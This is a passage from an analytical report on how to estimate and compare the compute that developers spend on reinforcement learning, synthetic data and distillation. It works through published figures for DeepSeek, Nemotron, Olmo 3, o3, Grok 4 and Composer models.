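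With long contexts, the estimate of 2N FLOP per token is too low because it leaves out most of the arithmetic of attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. This arithmetic grows with the number of earlier tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide, so for each new token, attention takes about 4 × 126 × 16,384, or 8.3 million, FLOP per earlier token. The 2N estimate is 810 billion FLOP, so attention doubles the compute for a token once about 98,000 others precede it. Over a whole rollout of that length, attention adds about 50% to the 2N estimate.

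Erben and colleagues recommend more detailed formulas if training moves mainly to sequences of more than 100,000 tokens. Smaller models need them at shorter lengths. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with a width of 4,096, attention adds as much compute as the standard formula counts once sequences reach about 30,000 tokens. Some newer models use forms of attention that take less compute, so the calculation must include details of the architecture as well as the parameter count.

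The update can also take less than 6N FLOP per token. With LoRA, which Wilhelm and Kao used, the developer freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Erben and colleagues count four FLOP per token for each frozen parameter, because the backward pass still goes through it but does not calculate how it should change.

### AlphaGo Zero as an extreme case

In language-model training, updating the model usually takes more arithmetic than generating the rollout. In the Go program AlphaGo Zero, however, generating a move took about 540 times as much arithmetic as training on it. The difference comes from how the program chose its moves, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Each simulation ended at a new position, which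 the neural network evaluated with one forward pass. The program used the results to choose its move, then stored the position it had moved from as a training example.

The search therefore took about 1,600 forward passes. Training on the position took one forward and one backward pass, which together use about as much compute as three forward passes. Dividing 1,600 by three gives 533, close to the ratio of 540. Counting each simulation as a full training pass would nearly triple the total.

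The ratio for a whole run also depends on how many times the program trained on each position. In the longer of their two runs, Silver and colleagues generated 29 million games and made 3.1 million updates with 2,048 positions each, or 6.3 billion positions in total. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the program generated 5.8 billion positions and trained on each about 1.1 times, which lowers the ratio slightly, to about 490. On the same assumption, the shorter run, with 4.9 million games and 700,000 updates, used each position about 1.5 times, for a ratio of about 365.

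At 2N per token for generation and 6N for the update, a language model would reach such a ratio only if it discarded all but about one in 1,600 of the tokens it generated. AlphaGo Zero used this compute for search. According to a blurb for the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode, the search suggests a better action at every move, whereas simple reinforcement learning for a language model has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer. Ratios from game-playing programs are therefore a poor guide to language models, unless a developer trains the model with a similar search.

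### Synthetic data

The arithmetic for synthetic data is simpler, because the generator does not have to keep pace with the model in training. Let G be the generator's active parameters, N those of the student (the model that trains on the data), and q the share of generated tokens that the developer keeps. Each token in the final dataset takes 2G ÷ q to generate and 6N to train on once. The ratio between the two is:

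generation ÷ training = G ÷ (3 × N × q)

If the generator is as large as the student and the developer keeps every sample, generating the data takes a third as much compute as training on it. If the developer keeps one sample in ten, as in the European Commission's example, generation takes 3.3 times as much compute as training. The ratio is also 3.3 if the developer keeps every sample but the generator is ten times the size of the student. Training on the data several times lowers the ratio, since the developer generates it only once.

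Suppose a 10-billion-parameter student model trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A 40-billion-parameter model generated 2 trillion of those tokens, plus another 2 trillion that the developer discarded. Generating all 4 trillion took 2 × 40 billion × 4 trillion, or 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Only a fifth of the corpus is synthetic, but generating it took 53% as much compute as the pretraining run. A figure that covers only pretraining would omit this compute, as would Epoch AI's usual estimates, which add pretraining and post-training but exclude synthetic data generation.

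The compute total also includes the tokens the generator reads. If it rewrites web pages into new versions of similar length, reading the originals roughly doubles the compute. A separate model that checks the quality of the output adds two FLOP per parameter for each token it reads. If a developer uses another company's closed model as the generator, G is unknown and the estimate depends on a guess.

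Some generated material never enters the token count. Epoch AI reports that the developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2 used models to build environments for post-training, including tools, tasks and grading criteria. An analyst who estimated the compute used for generation from the size of the training corpus would miss this work.

The same arithmetic can apply to distillation, even when it produces no new text. The larger model, or teacher, processes existing text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the student is trained to match those probabilities. The teacher's forward pass takes 2G per token, so the ratio is again G ÷ 3N. Whether to count the teacher's own training makes a far bigger difference. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that took 3% as much compute to train as its teacher, BERT. If all of BERT's training belongs in the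 total, a figure for DistilBERT alone leaves out more than 30 times the compute it includes. Assigning all of it to DistilBERT would be generous, since BERT was also a useful model in its own right.

Several student models can share one dataset or one teacher. To estimate the compute needed to make one of these models from scratch, an analyst could include all the compute used to produce the shared dataset or teacher. To compare the total compute of two developers, the analyst should count the compute for each dataset once, however many models used it.

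### Why FLOP, chip-hours and dollars give different shares

A forward pass takes the same arithmetic whether a model writes a text or reads it. Writing takes much longer because the model must finish each token before starting the next, and the chip must fetch the parameters from memory again for every token. When the model reads a finished text, it can process thousands of tokens at once.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second but read only about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second from its memory. If each parameter takes up two bytes, the chip could perform almost 600 FLOP in the time it takes to read one parameter. Each rollout needs only two FLOP per parameter to generate its next token, so the chip would have to process about 300 rollouts at once to reach full utilisation. With 30, utilisation cannot exceed about 10%. Long rollouts reduce it further because their stored intermediate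 results take up memory and must also be read from it. For this reason, Epoch AI's index of hardware for inference (running a trained model) also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

Reinforcement learning adds waiting time because rollouts in the same batch differ in length, and chips that finish early may sit idle until the longest rollout ends. Developers can reduce the wait by starting new rollouts before the model update is complete, but those rollouts come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Synthetic data generation usually doesn't have to finish before a model update, so it can run in larger batches and probably reaches higher utilisation.

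The next table applies this to the worked example with a reference model. For illustration, it assumes that utilisation is 10% for generation and 40% for everything else, and that the developer generates rollouts on similar chips rented at half the usual price.

| Work | Share of FLOP | Share of chip-hours | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 20% | 50% | 33% |
| Running the reference model | 20% | 12.5% | 17% |
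| Updating the parameters | 60% | 37.5% | 50% |

If pretraining runs at 40% utilisation, the reinforcement-learning run takes 21% as much arithmetic as pretraining but 34% as many chip-hours. If utilisation during generation fell to 5%, the run would take half as many chip-hours as pretraining. A developer could then accurately describe the same run as a fifth or a half of pretraining, depending on whether it counted arithmetic or chip-hours.

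Compute for generation could plausibly cost less because generation does not need one enormous cluster. Erben and colleagues note that inference can run efficiently across smaller, scattered sites. Tool environments add costs for ordinary processors, and the FLOP total does not include these. Epoch AI had to make several assumptions to convert FLOP into dollars when it compared MiniMax's and Z.ai's training runs with the companies' research spending. A large share of generation would make such a conversion less certain.

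An analyst who starts from chip-hours can err in the other direction. Applying a typical training utilisation of 40% to chips that generated rollouts at 10% would overstate the FLOP fourfold. The estimate also depends on number format, because many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and a developer may use 8-bit numbers for generation and 16-bit numbers for training. If both jobs share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smaller format, though they accept that this may overstate the total.

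### A proposal to report the parts separately

Wilhelm and Kao propose that developers publish separate FLOP figures for rollouts, updates and evaluating rewards, along with the total and the share used for updates. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on math problems, with two rollouts per problem. They compared simple rules for grading answers with feedback from reward models, at similar total compute.

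When rules graded the 3-billion-parameter model's answers, the run with the highest training reward spent about 72% of its compute on updates. When the 7-billion-parameter reward model graded them, the run with the highest reward spent about 44%. These shares follow almost entirely from how Wilhelm and Kao count compute. Their formula gives 72% without the reward model and 43% with it, assuming two FLOP per parameter for a forward pass, six for a full update and their adjustment for LoRA. The lower share therefore does not mean that a model needs less updating when a reward model grades it, and Wilhelm and Kao warn against that reading.

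The result supports the case for separate figures. At equal total compute, the run with rule-based grading could do about 1.6 times as much updating as the run with the reward model. A single total would hide this difference, though experiments are needed to measure how much a model gains from the extra updating.

Developers' breakdowns would be comparable only if they also published their assumptions. Wilhelm and Kao count a LoRA update as at least 85% of the compute of a full update, or about 5.1 FLOP per parameter if a full update takes six. Using the four FLOP that Erben and colleagues give for frozen parameters instead would lower the update shares to about 67% and 38%. The framework also has no separate entry for the reference model, so one developer might report its compute under updates and another under rewards.

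Token counts would resolve much of this, and Wilhelm and Kao recorded them for every run. If a developer published how many tokens it generated and how many it trained on, outsiders could work out how much it discarded and apply the same figure for compute per token to every model. They would still need chip-hours to know how much hardware the rollouts occupied, because the framework's FLOP estimates do not account for all hardware effects.

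## What open-weight developers report about reinforcement learning

The developers discussed here report reinforcement learning in chip-hours, dollars, days or as a percentage of pretraining, and seldom in tokens. Their figures range from well under 1% of pretraining compute to more than 10%, partly because they used different amounts of compute and partly because they chose to include different things. DeepSeek has published figures for three related models, which allow a comparison within one company over a year.

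### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, or about 0.2% of the pretraining figure. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million.

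DeepSeek says this total covers only V3's official training and excludes earlier research and ablation runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It almost certainly also excludes the training of the R1-series model from which DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability to V3 during post-training. Five thousand chip-hours would not have been enough to train such a model, since DeepSeek later reported that R1-Zero, a model in that series, took about 101,000.

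DeepSeek released R1 itself in January 2025. Starting from V3's pretrained base, the company first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. It used cleaned-up R1-Zero outputs as part of a fine-tuning set, fine-tuned the V3 base on that set, and then ran more reinforcement learning to produce R1. The original paper gave no cost, so Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated the number of tokens in the R1-Zero run:

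8,000 steps × 1,024 problems × 64 attempts × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

Epoch AI counted eight FLOP per active parameter for each token, four for generation and four for the backward pass. The generation figure is twice the usual one because V3's form of attention requires an unusual amount of arithmetic. The result was 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of the 3 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI calculated for V3's pretraining. Epoch AI took the step count and the average length from DeepSeek's charts. It took the numbers of problems and attempts, which it called the biggest source of uncertainty, from an earlier DeepSeek project.

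Epoch AI settled on an estimate of about $1 million for all of R1's post-training. Its later *How far can reasoning models scale* described the reasoning stage as about 20% of the cost of pretraining V3. Erben and colleagues cite about 20% as a share of R1's whole budget, but that share would be closer to 17% on Epoch AI's numbers.

DeepSeek published its own figures in September 2025, with the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same number. Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, equal to 5.5% of those used to pretrain V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives the published cost as $294,000, which is 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each.

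Epoch AI's estimate of $1 million was more than three times as high. It also assumed a price of $2 per hour, so the difference came from the number of chip-hours, of which $1 million would have bought 500,000. Its estimate of the R1-Zero run's length, seven to eight days, was close to the actual eight and a quarter, but it assumed that DeepSeek used all 2,048 chips in its cluster, when DeepSeek used a quarter of them.

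The reported hours also rule out the FLOP estimate. To perform 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP in R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours, each chip would have needed to sustain about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is more than the H800's peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI suggested that half as many problems per step might be right. That would still require 56% utilisation, compared with about 23% in V3's pretraining, so the real batches were probably smaller still.

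The share in FLOP may be lower than 5.5%, because generating rollouts uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI's comparison of research and training budgets assumes utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining. At the assumed utilisation for reinforcement learning, the 142,000 chip-hours used for R1-Zero and R1 amount to between 4 × 10²² and 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 1% to 5% of V3's pretraining compute. Based on DeepSeek's chip-hours, the uncounted ratio for R1's post-training is about 0.055, compared with the 0.25 that a 20% share implies.

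The $294,000 covers only the H800 hours for R1 itself, so it excludes the V3 base and the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model. Some press coverage treated it as the full cost of R1. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek spent $294,000 to train its popular AI model* called it the company's first published figure for training expenses, although the V3 report had given one nine months earlier. With the base included, R1 cost about $5.9 million, so comparing $294,000 with the full training cost of a closed model understates R1's cost by a factor of about 20.

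### Nvidia, Microsoft and the Allen Institute

*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes how Nvidia derived its models from Meta's Llama 3 family. Llama-Nemotron Ultra has 253 billion parameters, and only Llama 3.1 405B is large enough to be its source. Epoch AI puts Ultra's reinforcement learning at about 140,000 H100-hours, which it converts to around 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of pretraining compute. That 10²³ FLOP is about 0.3% of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta reports for Llama 3.1 405B.

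Nvidia therefore used almost exactly as many chip-hours for reinforcement learning as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero and R1 together, on a broadly similar chip. Nvidia's percentage is far lower mostly because Meta's base model took more than 11 times as much compute to pretrain as V3. A low percentage can result from a large amount of pretraining compute as easily as from a small amount of reinforcement learning.

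The conversion to 10²³ FLOP implies utilisation of about 20%, the top of Epoch AI's range for reinforcement learning, so the true figure may be lower. The figure also covers only one stage of training, which came after Nvidia had searched for a more efficient architecture, distilled knowledge into the new model, continued pretraining and run supervised fine-tuning.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10²⁰ FLOP in its reasoning phase, less than a thousandth of Nvidia's figure, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, an account of Epoch AI's analysis. The Decoder cautions that "reasoning training" has no precise definition and that it is often unclear whether an estimate includes supervised fine-tuning. Both companies also relied heavily on text generated by other models, so their own reinforcement learning may account for only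 part of what their models learned.

The Allen Institute reports Olmo 3's training mainly in days. *Olmo 3* argues that the single dollar figure developers usually give does not represent the resources that training takes. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days of training. The paper also estimates a cost of $2.75 million at $2 per H100-hour, which matches 1,024 chips running for all 56 days, even though part of pretraining used only 512.

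The chip-hours that Morrison and colleagues recorded allow a closer estimate. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, everything after pretraining took about 170,000 H100-hours, or 16% of the number used for pretraining. That figure includes mid-training and training on long documents, so post-training alone must have taken less. Reinforcement learning took less still, because the same nine days also covered supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Testing intermediate versions of the model used a larger share of the compute than it had during pretraining, because reasoning models write long answers to benchmark questions.

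### DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4

In December 2025, DeepSeek itself stated a post-training share for the first time in this series. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training compute budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". This is a minimum, and it is unclear from the wording whether DeepSeek measured cost in chip-hours, dollars or FLOP.

It is also unclear which pretraining the 10% refers to. DeepSeek built V3.2 from a late version of V3.1 and then trained it on another 944 billion tokens to adapt it to a form of attention that uses less compute. By the parameter estimate, this training took 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 6% of V3's original pretraining and probably more than all of R1's reinforcement learning. If the 10% refers to V3's original 2.664 million chip-hours, V3.2's post-training took at least 266,000 chip-hours, which is 1.8 times R1's total and more than 50 times what V3's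 post-training took.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate pretraining compute. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek describes the post-training methods and software at length but gives no post-training compute budget comparable to the one for V3.2.

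A FLOP count for the main training runs could miss much of DeepSeek's work. When simple rules can't grade a task, DeepSeek uses the model being trained as the grader and applies reinforcement learning to its grading too. For tasks with tools, the company built a system that manages hundreds of thousands of isolated computing environments at once in a single cluster. Much of the work in these environments runs on ordinary processors, which neither FLOP estimates nor AI-chip hours include.

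The table lists the models with a published or estimated post-training figure. DeepSeek stated the percentage for V3.2, and the percentages marked "calculated" are worked out from the figures in the table.

| Model and date of figure | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning or post-training | Relative to pretraining | What the post-training figure excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 2.664 million H800-hours | 5,000 H800-hours for all post-training | 0.2% (calculated) | Research, ablation runs and, almost certainly, training the R1-series model that taught V3 |
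| DeepSeek-R1, September 2025 | 2.664 million H800-hours (V3) | 147,000 H800-hours, including R1-Zero and fine-tuning data | 5.5% (calculated) | Experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 140,000 H100-hours, about 10²³ FLOP, for reinforcement learning | 0.3% (calculated) | Architecture search, distillation, continued pretraining and fine-tuning |
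| Phi-4-reasoning, 2025 | – | Under 10²⁰ FLOP for the reasoning phase | – | Unclear, because the phase has no standard definition |
| Olmo 3 32B reasoning model, December 2025 | 1.05 million H100-hours | Under 170,000 H100-hours for all post-training | Under 16% (calculated) | Data generation and most experiments |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | V3's pretraining plus later additions | Given only as a percentage | Over 10% (developer) | Unclear whether it covers the specialist models |

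### Whose compute counts when developers merge specialists

The uncertainty about V3.2 in the last row comes from a change in how developers organise post-training. Many now train several copies of a base model, each by reinforcement learning in one field such as mathematics or programming, and then combine the results, instead of putting one model through a single sequence of stages. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* gives two reasons. Training for mathematics, programming and tool use in one run eventually improves one ability at the expense of another, and separate teams can work on different specialist models in parallel.

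For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models in six fields, as well as models for writing and general questions. The specialists generated training data for the final model, which then went through thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says that each specialist was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, but does not make clear whether the 10% budget includes this work. If the budget was exactly 10% of V3's pretraining and was divided equally among the six specialists and the final model, each would have received about 38,000 H800-hours, slightly less than R1's 80-hour run used. That is possible, but modest for training that DeepSeek calls large-scale, so the total may have been well above 10%, or the budget may exclude some of the specialist training.

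For V4, DeepSeek replaced the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. The final model, or student, generates its own answers, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of a specialist that acts as its teacher. V4 has more than ten teachers. If one teacher of the student's size processes each answer, this step takes 10N FLOP per token: 2N for the student to generate the answer, 2N for the teacher to process it and 6N for the update. That is the same as for reinforcement learning with a reference model, and it excludes the compute used to train the teachers.

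Suppose a developer with a model like V3 trained ten specialists, each with as many chip-hours as R1-Zero, and then merged them in a run that used as many chip-hours as R1's own. The merging run would take 1.5% of the chip-hours of V3's pretraining, and the specialists would take 38%. The developer could accurately report post-training as 1.5% of pretraining if it specified that it was counting only the merging run, or as almost 40% if it also counted the specialists.

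DeepSeek has been inconsistent about whether a model's cost includes the earlier models used to train it. Its cost for R1 includes R1-Zero, which accounts for more than two-thirds of the chip-hours, even though R1-Zero's main role was to supply reasoning examples for R1. Its cost for V3 cannot include the R1-series model used to train V3. If R1-Zero were likewise excluded from R1's cost, R1's post-training would fall from 5.5% of pretraining to less than 2%.

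Other developers combine models differently. In a review of recent open models, VESSL AI's *How open models actually learn new abilities in 2026*, a blog post by an AI infrastructure company, describes several approaches:

- Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash learns from separately trained specialists, as V4 does, but uses a cheaper approximation that looks at only 64 of the teacher's candidate tokens at each position. The model has 15 billion active parameters and trained on 27 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
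- Zhipu's GLM-5 learns from its own checkpoints, the versions saved at the end of earlier training stages. A total that covers every stage already includes the training of these teachers.
- Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Thinking, from September 2025, merges the parameters of three specialists directly and then has a short period of general reinforcement learning.
- Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 models with full reinforcement learning and distilled the smaller ones from larger models, reportedly with about a tenth of the chip-hours that full reinforcement learning would have taken.

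Kimi K2.5, by contrast, went through joint reinforcement learning on text and images, according to Interconnects' summary of its training recipe. A joint run makes the compute total less uncertain, because there are no separate specialist models to include.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, two developers who did the same amount of reinforcement learning on the same specialists but merged them differently could report very different training-compute totals. The compute used to train the specialists behind a model like LongCat-Flash-Thinking would count, because their parameters went into the merged model. The exemption for parent models in distillation would probably exclude the compute used to train the specialists behind V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash.

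### Whether the share is rising

During 2025, DeepSeek's post-training compute rose from 0.2% of pretraining compute for V3 to 5.5% for R1 and more than 10% for V3.2. The first increase partly reflects a change in the kind of model, since DeepSeek trained V3 mainly as a conventional chatbot and R1 to reason at length. R1 and V3.2 are both reasoning models, so comparing them is fairer. Between them, the percentage rose by a factor of at least 1.8. The R1 figure includes R1-Zero, so the like-for-like increase would be larger if the V3.2 figure leaves out the specialist models.

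The other figures don't establish a trend. The shares for Nvidia and Microsoft, from the first half of 2025, are low, and those for Olmo 3 and V3.2, from the end of the year, are the highest. But the models also differ in size, in the compute used to train their base models and in the stages that the figures cover. Six models from four developers are too few to separate the effect of time from these differences.

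For 2026, the evidence comes mostly from training methods. DeepSeek went from training specialists in six fields and two more general areas to using more than ten teachers. It also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, with different length limits. Interconnects reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June 2026, was trained with more than ten teachers and two rounds of distillation. Each added specialist needs its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and longer tasks need longer rollouts, so total post-training compute has very probably grown.

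It is harder to tell whether the share has grown, because pretraining grew as well. V4-Pro took about three times as much pretraining compute as V3. To keep post-training at 10% of pretraining, DeepSeek would have needed about 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP for V4-Pro's post-training, at least six times as much as R1's reinforcement learning probably took. At 10N per token, that is enough for about 2 trillion tokens, or fewer than 200 billion for each of ten specialists and the merging run. Post-training on that scale is plausible, but it would only keep the share at 10%.

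DeepSeek also made rollouts more efficient. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOP per token as V3.2, even though it has more active parameters. DeepSeek generates rollouts with 4-bit parameters for most of the network, which reduces memory traffic. If another job interrupts a rollout, the system saves the tokens already generated and resumes from there. DeepSeek could therefore have trained V4 on many more or much longer attempts without a matching rise in compute, so the number of specialists or training tasks is weak evidence of reinforcement learning's share of compute.

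### How typical these developers are

Developers choose when to publish such figures, and DeepSeek's choices fit the argument it was making each time. In the V3 report, it stressed how economical its training was and gave a low total. In the V3.2 report, it argued that open models were falling further behind closed ones on complex tasks, listed insufficient post-training compute as one of three causes, and gave a high percentage for its own model. Even if both figures are accurate, this selection matters, because a developer whose post-training compute was unremarkable would have had less reason to report it.

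DeepSeek's claim that other open-source developers invested too little in post-training also implies that V3.2 was unusual. If the claim was right, most of those developers were probably below 10% at the end of 2025. But DeepSeek had an interest in making the claim and could not see its competitors' records. It also lacked records for closed models, and inferred a difference in compute from a difference in performance.

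The Allen Institute publishes the most detail, but its recipe is simpler than those of the largest developers. In the Interconnects interview with Finbarr Timbers, who also worked on Olmo, Nathan Lambert says that organisational limits kept Olmo 3 to three stages, whereas large companies can assign many teams to specialists and tools. He doubts that a recipe centred on reinforcement learning would even have been useful for models of Olmo's size. Companies with larger models may therefore exceed the share of up to 16% at this small non-profit, but they may not, because their pretraining budgets are also much larger.

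Nvidia's figure is unrepresentative for a different reason. Nvidia started with a model that Meta had already pretrained with a large amount of compute and then fine-tuned, so the 0.3% covers only adding reasoning to an existing model. A developer that pretrains its own base model and plans its post-training from the start divides its compute differently. For open-weight reasoning models of that kind from late 2025, the best-supported values are DeepSeek's minimum of 10% and Olmo 3's maximum of 16%. The true figure could be higher, mainly because of the compute used to train separate specialist models.

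## What can be inferred about reinforcement learning in closed models

Developers of closed models have mostly described their reinforcement learning compute in multiples, such as ten times as much as for the previous model. To convert a multiple into FLOP, an analyst needs a figure for the earlier model's compute from another source, and that figure is usually the most uncertain part of the calculation.

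### OpenAI's tenfold increase from o1 to o3

When OpenAI launched its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it showed a chart of training compute against scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students. The final version of o3 had ten times the training compute of the final version of o1, released four months earlier. In its launch post, OpenAI (2025) mentioned "an additional order of magnitude" in training compute, under a heading about scaling reinforcement learning. OpenAI didn't give the total training compute in the chart or the post.

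The chart probably shows only reinforcement-learning compute. Epoch AI points out that the earliest version of o1 on the chart had about 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scored around 25% on AIME. If the axis showed total compute and o3 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the early version would have taken 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half a percent of what Meta used for Llama 2 70B in 2023. A model trained with so little compute would probably solve almost no AIME problems.

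OpenAI has not published a compute figure for o1, so Epoch AI used DeepSeek's R1 as a stand-in because the two models had similar benchmark scores. Ten times Epoch AI's original estimate for R1 gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for o3. DeepSeek's published chip-hours imply a lower range for R1, and ten times that range is 4 × 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. New information about another company's model thus lowers the o3 estimate by a factor of four to 15.

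R1 may also be a poor stand-in for OpenAI's o1. o1 costs much more to run, so it is probably larger and needs more FLOP per rollout token. But OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023 and may have needed fewer rollouts. Similar scores are also weak evidence of similar compute. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which was first trained on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's o3-mini, scores well too, although its reinforcement learning took at most 1/400 as much compute as R1's.

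A remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests a rough upper limit on the reinforcement learning compute used for early reasoning models. In January 2025, he wrote that every developer was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Companies were trying to increase it to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Epoch AI equates hundreds of millions of dollars with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and infers that reasoning models up to that point had used far less. But Amodei could only guess at his competitors' spending, the $0.1 million and $1 million figures may not refer to any particular model, and he was writing three months before o3's release.

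Using R1 for the low estimate and Amodei's remark for the high one puts o3's reinforcement learning between 4 × 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a 250-fold range. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which it estimates took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the base model took that much, reinforcement learning used between 1% and 260% as much compute as pretraining. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, argues from OpenAI's benchmark data that such large increases in reinforcement learning compute were possible only because it started from a very low base. His argument favours the lower part of the range but does not narrow it to a usable percentage.

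### xAI's claims about Grok 4

xAI made a stronger claim three months later. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 chips, with more than ten times as much compute as before. Stephanie Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the comparison was with Grok 3. A slide at the launch event also showed the same amount of pretraining compute for both models.

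If all three claims refer to FLOP, and P is the pretraining compute of each model, then reinforcement learning took about P for Grok 4 and about 0.1P for Grok 3. Total training compute therefore rose from about 1.1P to 2P, a factor of about 1.8.

At Grok 4's launch, Elon Musk said the model had "100 times more training than Grok 2", with a tenfold increase at each generation, according to R&D World. For total compute to have grown tenfold between Grok 3 and Grok 4, reinforcement learning would have had to use ten times as much compute as pretraining, so the second increase makes sense only as growth in reinforcement learning compute. Multiplying Epoch AI's estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Grok 2 by 100 would give 3 × 10²⁷, six times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

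"Pretraining scale" is also ambiguous, because it could mean equal FLOP, equal chip-hours or an equal number of chips. With equal chip-hours, reinforcement learning would use a third as many FLOP as pretraining at the low ends of Epoch AI's utilisation ranges, and 57% as many at the high ends. If xAI meant only the number of chips, the FLOP used for reinforcement learning would depend on how long the run took, which xAI did not say. Each month on 200,000 H100s at 5% to 20% utilisation would provide between 2.6 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

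Outside estimates of Grok 4's total training compute do not establish how much went to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI puts the total at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and calls it the largest known training run. An equal split would give 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reinforcement learning, while a ratio of one to three would give it 1.25 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's list of large models has Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶. If nearly all of that was pretraining, and xAI used the same amount for Grok 4, only about 4 × 10²⁵ would remain for reinforcement learning, which would be less than a tenth of pretraining and would contradict xAI's claim. But Epoch AI warns that its figures for Grok 4 rest largely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague", so the difference between two rough estimates is weak evidence against the claim.

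Even 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be more than 250 times the compute probably used for R1's reinforcement learning. xAI therefore very likely used a large amount of compute for reinforcement learning, although it could be anywhere from under 10% to about 100% of the amount used for pretraining. The launch claims deserve some caution because xAI was promoting a product. Its co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as any rival model, which xAI could not have verified without its rivals' unpublished figures.

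### Composer 1.5 and its unnamed base model

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has claimed an even higher ratio. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) describes a coding model that Cursor made by scaling reinforcement learning "20x further" on the same pretrained model as Composer 1. Post-training took more compute than the base model's pretraining.

Cursor did not name the base model that Composer 1 and 1.5 share, or its developer. According to the blogger Simon Willison, a Cursor researcher who was asked whether Composer 1 was a fine-tuned open-source model answered only that the company focused on reinforcement learning after pretraining. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast episode with one of Composer's developers, describes mid-training and reinforcement learning on top of an open-source base, without specifying the version. Cursor did name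 Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the base of the later Composer 2. Kimi K2.5 came out after Composer 1, so it cannot be the base of the earlier models. Another company probably pretrained that base too, but its identity is not public.

Cursor said only that Composer 1.5's post-training used more compute than its base model's pretraining, which cannot be converted to FLOP without knowing the base model. If the base took as much pretraining compute as DeepSeek-V3, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, post-training took more than that, at least 20 times as much as R1's reinforcement learning. A smaller base with 10 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would lower the minimum to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Cursor's statement does not set a maximum.

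The twentyfold increase also gives a rough figure for Composer 1. If Composer 1.5's post-training compute was only just above its pretraining compute, and nearly all of it went to reinforcement learning, then Composer 1's reinforcement learning used about 5% as much compute as pretraining. Cursor would then have raised this ratio from about 5% to more than 100% within a few months, on the same base model.

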